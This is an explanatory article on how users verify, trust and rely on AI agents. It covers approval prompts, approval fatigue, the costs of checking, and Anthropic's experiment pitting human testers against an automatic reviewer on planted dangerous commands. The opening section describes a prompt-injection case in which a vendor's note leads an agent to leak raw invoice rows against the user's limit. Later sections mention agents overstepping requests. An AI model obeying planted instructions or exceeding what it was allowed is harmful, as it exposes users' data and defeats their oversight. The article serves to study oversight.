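# Verifiability and User Trust in AI Agents: The Cost of Checking and the Risk of Relying

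## What do verifiability, trust and reliance mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers in text. Agents search inboxes, edit files, run commands on a computer, buy things and send messages on a user's behalf. Some of these actions do damage when they go wrong, so developers give users ways to check the work. The most common is the *approval prompt*, a request for the user to allow or refuse a specific action before the agent takes it. Research on how people handle such checks predates AI agents and grew out of studies of autopilots, factory automation and computer security warnings.

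*Verifiability* is how easily and reliably a user can check whether an agent's action or result is right. *Trust* is the user's belief or attitude that the agent will do what the user wants. *Reliance* is the user's act of accepting the agent's action or result, with or without checking it. Trust and reliance occur without each other often enough that a measure of one is a poor guide to the other, though everyday speech treats them as the same thing.

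### One task and the places to check it

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an office task that shows where the difficulties lie. In a version with a few details added, a bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices by matching each one to a payment in the firm's accounts, and then to email a summary to an outside auditor. The bookkeeper says the auditor may receive "summary totals only".

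Before any work starts, the bookkeeper can read the agent's plan and approve or correct it (*plan review*). A five-line plan takes less than a minute to read, and changes take the least effort at this stage. The bookkeeper can say, for example, that the totals can go in the body of the email, with no attachment. But a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. It would not have listed the agent's actions in the case that Hossain and colleagues describe, where instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.

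Individual actions can also be hard to judge from the request alone. For example, an agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has allowed the email tool, the auditor is the right recipient and the file name is unremarkable. But it is wrong because of where the file's contents came from, several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues went on to test a prompt that shows the reviewer this history. Even a single command can hide what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a one-line request to run a setup script, which appears routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

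The bookkeeper can also read the *trace*, the record an agent shows of its work, which can include actions, stated reasons, screenshots and sources. The trace includes the step that put raw rows into the file, but the bookkeeper still has to find that step and connect it to the email. An agent may also pause at a *checkpoint*, such as after matching the invoices and before writing to anyone, so the user can confirm the work so far.

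Last, the bookkeeper can check the result by opening the sent email, adding up the totals and looking at the attachment. This may be early enough to undo a mistake in an edited spreadsheet, since the old version is still there, but it is too late for the email, because the auditor already has the rows.

Software developers who work with agents check the agents' work in all of these places. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identified four kinds of oversight among them. Co-planning covers the plan, post hoc review covers the result, and real-time monitoring covers the actions and the trace as they appear. The fourth, a priori control, means setting limits before handing over the task, as the bookkeeper did with the restriction on totals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that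 practitioners understand agents mainly through outputs, changes, logs and reasoning traces, and are much less sure how an agent uses data or makes decisions out of view.

How easily a user can verify an agent's work depends on what they are checking, and one task can involve both easy and hard checks. Adding up a column of totals is easy, but confirming that the agent matched each invoice to the right payment may mean doing the matching again. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, repeats an example from earlier work. If an AI system answers only "yes" when asked whether a maze has a way through, the user must solve the maze to check the answer, but if the system draws the path, the user can simply follow it.

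Trust in an agent also depends on whether it should have taken an action at all, a question that *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) treats as central to trust in systems that act. For example, an agent could be wrong to send report.csv even if every figure in it is correct.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The standard account comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review written long before language models. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Drawing on an older theory of behaviour, Lee and See argue that beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to reliance only as far as circumstances permit. Workload, lack of time, effort and the person's confidence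 in their own ability can all affect whether they act on the intention.

So a bookkeeper may approve the email despite real doubts because the audit is due at five o'clock. Another may think highly of the agent and still open every attachment because the firm requires it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they doubted the accuracy of AI but used it anyway. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Salerno and colleagues similarly argue that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, and that designers should not read it as a settled preference.

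A general inclination to trust machines is a poor predictor of how people behave with them. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. This is one result under one condition, but it is a good reason to measure what people do as well as what they say about themselves.

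More trust is not always better, because trust may not fit the facts. Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They also describe trust by its *resolution*, which is how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability, and its *specificity*, which is whether it attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Suppose an agent adds up totals almost perfectly but often mismatches invoices in foreign currencies. A bookkeeper with one overall impression ("it's pretty good") will check both jobs equally, which wastes effort on the totals and leaves the currency errors in place. To match reliance to the agent's reliability, the bookkeeper would accept the totals and check the foreign-currency invoices closely.

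Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two errors in how people rely on automation. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard for how people will perform afterwards, which makes the human job a by-product of the automation. The invoice task comes close to this if the user's only remaining part is to click "approve".

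### The four outcomes of a decision

An action that an agent proposes is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts or refuses it. Passi and colleagues describe the same four combinations for AI outputs in general.

| | User accepts | User refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Action is right** | Correct reliance: the totals go to the auditor | Under-reliance: the bookkeeper redoes work that was fine |
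| **Action is wrong** | Over-reliance: the raw rows go to the auditor | Correct refusal: the bookkeeper stops the email |

*Over-reliance* is accepting an agent's output or action when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting or redoing its work when it is right. These terms correspond to misuse and disuse, but apply to a single decision.

Counting many decisions in the grid gives two rates, both concerned with wrong actions that do harm. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer blocks, and the *false block rate* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. The reviewer can be a person or an *automatic reviewer*, a separate model or rule set that allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Other sources report rates that convert easily to these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-negative rate, which is 100% minus the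 catch rate, and a false-positive rate, which is the false block rate. Hossain and colleagues report the share of unsafe requests approved and the share of legitimate requests approved. They report both because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless.

The approval rate, by contrast, mixes both rows of the grid, and alone it proves almost nothing. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 97 are safe and 3 are harmful. Four reviewers might respond like this:

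| Reviewer | Safe actions approved | Harmful actions approved | Approval rate | Catch rate | False block rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes no mistakes | 97 | 0 | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Stops one harmful action and two safe ones | 95 | 2 | 97% | 33% | 2.1% |
| Stops three safe actions | 94 | 3 | 97% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Approves everything | 97 | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first three have the same approval rate, even though they range from perfect to useless. If h is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of harmful actions caught, and f the share of harmless actions blocked, the approval rate is h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 − f). With h at 3% and no false blocks, raising the catch rate from 0% to 100% lowers the approval rate only from 100% to 97%.

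A high approval rate is informative only when we know something about how many of the actions were harmful. If 10 of 100 actions were harmful, a reviewer who refused only 3 must have approved at least 7 harmful ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. Anthropic therefore needed a separate experiment with planted dangerous commands to measure the human catch rate, which was 13.6%.

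Rare harm can also lead to disuse. Parasuraman and Riley observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often produce them by ignoring how seldom the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful, and an automatic reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions but also blocks 10% of the harmless ones. It raises 27 correct alarms and 97 false ones, so nearly four in five alarms are mistaken, and a user who sees them all will learn to approve the flagged actions without checking.

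Measuring reliance raises the same problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice, all of which measured whether reliance was appropriate. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching to its answer, because a person who simply complies with an accurate system will often agree with it and make accurate decisions without telling good advice from bad. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices.

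The grid has limits too. It requires a known right answer and treats each action as wholly right or wholly wrong, whereas a summary can be correct for 40 suppliers and wrong for one. It also classifies decisions by their outcomes. Passi and colleagues relay a thought experiment in which a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is uncertain, follows the AI and hits its one error in 100,000, the grid counts this as over-reliance, though hardly anyone would call the choice unreasonable. For repeated decisions about a known kind of action, it makes more sense to ask whether the user's policy was sensible given the agent's record and the harm an error would do. The grid is still needed to establish that record.

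### Four ways that checking fails

A bookkeeper may let the raw rows go out for quite different reasons, and researchers have a separate term for each.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people who overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and people who act on its incorrect advice, sometimes because they think its judgement is better than their own. For example, a bookkeeper might accept an agent's statement that report.csv contains totals without checking the file. This can happen on the first prompt, even when the bookkeeper is not busy.

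*Complacency* is watching an automated process less closely than it needs. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Here, the bookkeeper is on the phone to a supplier while the agent works. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, and the review aimed to explain both with one model of attention, but complacency depends on what else the person is doing.

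*Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated prompt or warning. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell during the week and recovered only partly between days. Warnings whose appearance changed held attention better. In an appendix, Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit. A habit is a learned action, such as clicking "approve", while habituation happens involuntarily and without awareness, before any action. So the bookkeeper may not notice that today's prompt differs from yesterday's.

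*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention caused by many approval prompts, which leads users to approve by reflex. It comes from the work of deciding repeatedly, which redesigning the prompt's appearance would not remove. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports and found 80 in which actions were approved automatically. Some users had switched to a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

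All four look identical in a log of approvals, but they need different remedies. A prompt that changes colour may help against habituation but will do little for a user who believes the agent knows best.

### Why more checking can mean less safety

Each added check can prevent harm, but it also takes time and wears down the attention that later checks depend on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) treats approval during a task as a trade-off between fatigue and security. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become a formality long before any failure reveals it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and claims that "Oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events where their judgement matters most. That is a strong claim about skill over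 the long run, but simple arithmetic is enough to show the short-run problem of limited time and attention.

In the earlier example of 100 actions with 3 harmful ones, suppose 2 of the 3 are among 5 actions that anyone would recognise as risky, such as sending files outside the firm. If the agent asks about only those 5, and a fresh bookkeeper catches 80% of the harmful actions they check, the expected number stopped is 1.6. Asking about all 100 takes 25 minutes, at fifteen seconds each, and if the catch rate drops to 20%, the expected number stopped is 0.6. These figures are invented, but in this example asking about everything stops more harm than asking about the 5 only if the bookkeeper's catch rate, averaged over the three harmful actions, stays above 53%.

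## When does checking an agent cost more than it is worth?

A check on an agent's action pays for itself if the harm it prevents, averaged over many actions, costs more than the time and attention it takes. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, d the chance that the check catches a harmful action, L the loss avoided by catching it and c the cost of the check. The check pays if:

p × d × L > c

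Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, that catching a harmful action avoids a $500 loss, and that each check takes 20 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour, or $0.33. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions saves an average of $0.45 per check, which is more than the check costs. People answering approval prompts in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of harmful actions. At that rate, each check saves an average of $0.07, which is less than it costs.

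| Catch rate | Average saving per check | Longest check that pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $0.45 | 27 seconds |
| 67% | $0.33 | 20 seconds |
| 13.6% | $0.07 | 4 seconds |

A reviewer at 13.6% could still justify spending the 20 seconds if harmful actions were five times as common, or if each cost about $2,450.

The loss, L, depends heavily on whether the user can undo the action. For a spoiled spreadsheet that the user can restore, L may be five minutes' work, or $5, so even a perfect check against a 1-in-1,000 risk is worth half a cent. For the invoice rows emailed to the auditor, L could run to thousands of dollars.

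A longer check is worthwhile only if the extra harm it prevents outweighs the extra time it takes. Suppose a 20-second look catches 70% of harmful actions and a two-minute inspection catches 90%. If the extra 100 seconds cost $1.67 and save another $0.10, the user should take only the quick look.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar comparison for chains in which each step works from the previous step's output. Errors carry forward in these chains, so a check also protects later steps. If g is the chance that a step introduces a new error and ρ is the share of inherited errors that a check removes, the share of wrong outputs in a long chain settles at g / (g + ρ − gρ). When g is 1%, that share is 6.9% if each check removes 13.6% of inherited errors, and 1.1% if each removes 90%. The rule for a single action therefore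 undervalues checks early in a long task. But if most errors arise within the step itself, even a perfect check on its inputs helps little.

### How much time checking takes

Most measurements of real checking come from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. On AI-assisted tasks, screen recordings show that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

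The tools have improved since. METR (2026), which ran the trial, reports a follow-up in which developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

Monitoring an agent can take up much of a developer's time. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded the screens of ten experienced developers who were adding features to an unfamiliar application. They sorted the developers into four groups by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain it. Average monitoring time ranged from 11% to 38% of the session across the groups, not counting time spent reviewing the agent's changes. Monitoring time was more closely associated with understanding the code than with passing tests. The five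 developers who explained their work best spent 16 percentage points more of their time monitoring than the other five. The five whose code passed the most tests spent only 5.5 points more, and that gap nearly disappears when one participant is excluded. Another developer monitored for 12% of the session, passed 112 of 136 tests and then said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." With only ten participants, the study can suggest these patterns but not establish them.

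Surveys suggest that AI saves developers time on most tasks but not on review. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers over several months. In it, 82% said they spent less time writing code, and reviewing was the only one of six tasks on which developers saved no time on average. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. Sonar, which sells code-checking software and so has an interest in the result, reports that 38% of developers find AI code more effort to review than a human colleague's. One reason may be that AI produces solutions that are almost right, which take close reading to reject. According to ADTmag (2026), 66% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey had run into such solutions.

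All of these surveys rely on self-report, and the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how burdensome review feels than of how many hours it takes.

### Interruptions, waiting and fatigue

A 20-second check can take far more than 20 seconds of a developer's time if it breaks their concentration. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes during architecture or security work. Most approval prompts probably cause much shorter delays. But if one prompt in 50 breaks a developer's concentration for ten minutes, that adds $0.20 to the average cost of a check, and even the reviewer who catches 90% no longer breaks even.

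Watching an agent work and leaving it to run both have drawbacks. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like wasted time, and most participants could not make much sense of the trace. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, which often absorbed them for longer than they intended.

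Pu and colleagues then built a side chat that follows the run and lists decisions the agent has made for the user. In a test, the 16 participants switched away less and noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also reported higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing.

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies. Fortune (2026) reports that workers whose AI tasks needed more oversight described 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Harder jobs may both require more oversight of AI and tire people more, so the survey cannot establish that oversight caused the fatigue. Supervision can also be demanding even when agents reduce the workload. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers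 said that agents reduced their workload and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

### When checking takes as long as doing

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) gives the example of checking a statistical analysis. To judge whether the method suits the data, a reviewer needs the same knowledge as the person who chose it and has to do nearly as much thinking. A reviewer on a deadline is tempted to skim.

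*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the choice between doing a job and delegating it. In a simplified version, W is the time the user would need to do the job alone, A the time spent instructing and waiting for the agent, V the time to check the result, and q the chance that the result is right. If the check finds every error and the user then redoes the job from scratch, delegating saves time when A + V + (1 − q)W < W, or more simply:

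A + V < qW

If an agent is right 80% of the time, using it saves time on average only if instructing it, waiting for it and checking its work together take less than 80% of the time the job would take by hand.

On one subset of *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders rated it better than the expert's work 39% of the time. An expert who reviews one draft per task and redoes the failures works 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

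*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that review time limits how much a model can speed up an expert's work, however good the model is. If every draft passed review, the expert would work 3.56 times as fast, and a model that produced drafts instantly would raise this only to 3.7. GPT-5 is now an old model and its successors fail less often, but only faster review can raise the limit. The calculation assumes that reviewers never miss an error.

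Reviewers can save time if they can tell which output is safe to skip. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six document tasks from financial services. When a tool gave no indication of its confidence, the reviewer had to check all of the output. When the tool had to cite a source and state its confidence for each item, the reviewer could skip about half. The remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. For summaries of long documents, though, stated confidence was almost no help in telling which items were right.

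Ahuja concludes that a tool is worth using even under full review if checking its output takes much less work than producing it, as with copying set fields out of a fund document, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. Many developers already reason this way. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

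### Checking explanations or sources

The way a user checks an answer affects how much effort the check takes and what the user thinks of the agent. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) reports an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, which used cues such as "I'm not sure…" to prompt users to verify an agent's answers. The cues had positive effects on user experience, so a request to verify need not annoy people. Users who verified through the agent's explanations reported lower trust and reliance than users who checked the information sources, but found the experience more seamless.

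Plausibly, an explanation is easier to check because it is already on the screen, while a source takes the user elsewhere but gives firmer grounds for accepting the answer. If so, explanations lower c and sources raise d. The comparison does not establish which users relied on the agent more appropriately. However, *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites earlier studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, correct or not, while sources could improve calibration.

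Asisof and colleagues also stress that expertise reduces over-reliance and makes verification more efficient. The same link to a tax rule might take an accountant ten seconds to check and a novice ten minutes, so c depends on who is checking.

### How users escape the checks

Users can check less when checking takes too much effort. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who code with AI, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Nearly all respondents (99.1%) had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

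Some users also give plans little scrutiny. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without careful review. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Felder and colleagues also built a tool for reviewing plans more carefully. The 16 developers who tried it reported greater control but spent longer reviewing.

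Awareness of the danger does not seem to make people more careful. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who reported none. This association held after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

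Other users get rid of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any code the agent gives it. About 62% had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

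These users are behaving sensibly on the numbers in the opening example, where answering a prompt costs $0.33 and saves $0.07 on average. But a broad rule, such as allowing all Python code, also removes the check on the rare action that deserves one. If a command has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of doing harm but could wipe a database worth $50,000, a 20-second check by the same poor reviewer saves $6.80 on average, about twenty times its cost. The person who answers the prompts may also have reason to stop checking too soon, because most of the loss can fall on an employer or a customer.

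*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that some checks will come to cost more than they are worth, because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of having people verify it. It predicts that firms will then deploy the work unverified, even though checking it would still be technically possible.

Users can also check some tasks less than others. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who lets an automatic reviewer check most of the agent's work but goes back to verifying each action by hand when the agent touches production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against what the agent could get wrong and how catastrophic that would be.

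Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of automatic review ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging into a project) than non-users. Fewer interruptions could well raise output, and Vorwerck reports that the agent now works nine times longer between them. But the two groups may also differ in other ways. Productive developers may adopt new tools sooner, and teams with routine, well-tested work may be more willing to let an agent run. Developers can also raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

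Selection bias is hard to avoid even in an experiment. In METR's follow-up, 30% to 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. A convincing test of automatic review would switch it on for a random half of teams and compare how long the two groups took to complete tasks defined in advance.

### What users lose by redoing good work

Reviewers also refuse actions that are fine, and the simple break-even rule leaves this cost out. If f is the false block rate and R the cost of each mistaken refusal, a check pays only if:

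p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R

If the earlier reviewer, who catches 90% of harmful actions, also refuses one harmless action in 100, and each mistaken refusal causes 15 minutes of needless work ($15), the average cost of a check rises by $0.15, from $0.33 to $0.48. That is more than the $0.45 the check saves, so checking now loses money.

On the *GDPval* figures, an expert who reviews a good draft and then redoes the task anyway spends about 517 minutes, 28% more than without AI. If an agent gets 95% of such tasks right, and the reviewer rejects every bad draft and 10% of the good ones, needless rework averages 38 minutes per task, nearly twice the 20 minutes spent replacing bad drafts.

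Researchers can rarely count these losses in practice. The developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, but researchers cannot tell from that rate alone how many of the rejected ones were sound. Avoiding an agent can cost even more. One developer in METR's follow-up described tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. If that estimate is right, a user who does one such task alone out of distrust loses 18 hours, or $1,080 at $60 an hour. That is more than twice the $500 loss from a harmful action in the opening example.

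## Do people catch dangerous actions when they must approve each one?

The 13.6% catch rate used in the calculations above comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made automatic review the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was measuring their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

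The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands got past the tester but not the reviewer, and that 6 got past the reviewer but not the tester. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
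| **Reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Letting either these testers or the reviewer block a command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. The catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, a small gain for the time required. If each session had 30 prompts and each prompt took 20 seconds to answer, the testers would have needed about 175 hours to stop six more commands, or about 29 hours for each one.

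The testers also blocked only 5.2% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than 6. A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses, and these testers rarely did, probably because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models.

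Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth, which would explain part of the drop without fatigue.

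About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session, so fatigue that built up later cannot be the main problem. Shorter sessions would not have prevented most of the misses.

### Would people do better on their own code?

The sample of 1,053 testers gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 16%, so sampling error is small. People may behave differently when they have something to lose, which is a larger source of doubt.

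People may have good reason to be less careful in a test environment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they took more care at work than on personal projects. In Anthropic's experiment, a tester who read a command to delete everything and approved it because they thought the machine was disposable would count as having missed the danger. The same person might well refuse that command on a production database. The 13.6% catch rate is therefore probably too low for people who are protecting something they care about.

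Developers do not reliably review actions more carefully when the stakes are higher, though. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 respondents worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action covered, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who were careful with code were not clearly more careful with actions either. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. These are self-reports, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

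The planted command could have made the testers' job easier or harder. A clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise than one that slightly exceeds what the user asked for, and 63.6% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they checked unexpected requests more carefully. But an out-of-place command is also easier for the automatic reviewer to catch, because it compares each action with the user's instructions. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of the 52 real actions Anthropic tested it on in which the agent had overstepped. The experiment may therefore overstate the reviewer's performance somewhat, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is so large that this is unlikely to reverse the result.

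A bigger omission is that Anthropic doesn't report how often testers in the experiment blocked safe actions. Few testers can have refused every prompt, since 86% approved the dangerous command, but a reviewer has to approve safe actions as well as block dangerous ones, and the experiment measures only the blocking.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was testing its own product and used the findings to justify a new default. The vendor recorded the answers, which reduces this concern a little, but Anthropic still had influence over the commands and the setting. Nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment on developers' own projects.

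The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who has often warned about the security of coding agents, accepted the main conclusion on his weblog the next day. He wrote that "Confirmation fatigue is real" and that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that the reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to planted instructions.

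Anthropic had been more cautious in March, when it said that automatic review was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment does not contradict this, because the 13.6% result is an average across testers, and a minority may still have read every command and caught most of the dangerous ones. The result does suggest that such people are rare, at least in a test environment.

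### Harm in real sessions

To address doubts about the test environment, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, where 0 was a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

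Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every level of severity it tested.

Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from real code with real stakes, and nobody planted the harmful actions. But users chose their own review mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review when an agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work that can do serious damage, so more of them will end badly even if both kinds of review are equally good.

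The 6.3% and 2.4% are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. In a hypothetical example, each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 24 contain serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the real counts or assign users to a mode at random.

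The model that graded the sessions could also make mistakes, particularly in judging what a user had asked for. For these reasons, the comparison is weak evidence about how much safer automatic review is. Still, dangerous actions got through in sessions where users had to approve each one, which is evidence against the idea that such approval prevents nearly all serious harm on real projects.

### What approval rates add

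In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Neither rate alone shows how carefully users read the prompts.

The rise in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts, perhaps because users became less careful or because newer models proposed fewer commands worth refusing. The mix of users answering prompts may also have changed, since automatic review became available in March and anyone who switched to it stopped answering most prompts.

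Users refuse about 3% of ordinary approval prompts, most of them probably harmless. In the experiment, testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so at that stage they could tell dangerous commands from routine ones at least some of the time. After 50 prompts, they refused about 5%. The 3% and 5% figures come from different groups of people, but they suggest that late in a long session, people are only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

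Users are not simply unwilling to say no, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

Future approval rates will come from a different group of users. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in automatic review, and users who want to approve most file edits, shell commands and network access themselves must select manual mode. Those who do may be more careful than the average user was in August, so a lower approval rate among them would be weak evidence that people in general have become more attentive.

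### Experiments in which people caught more

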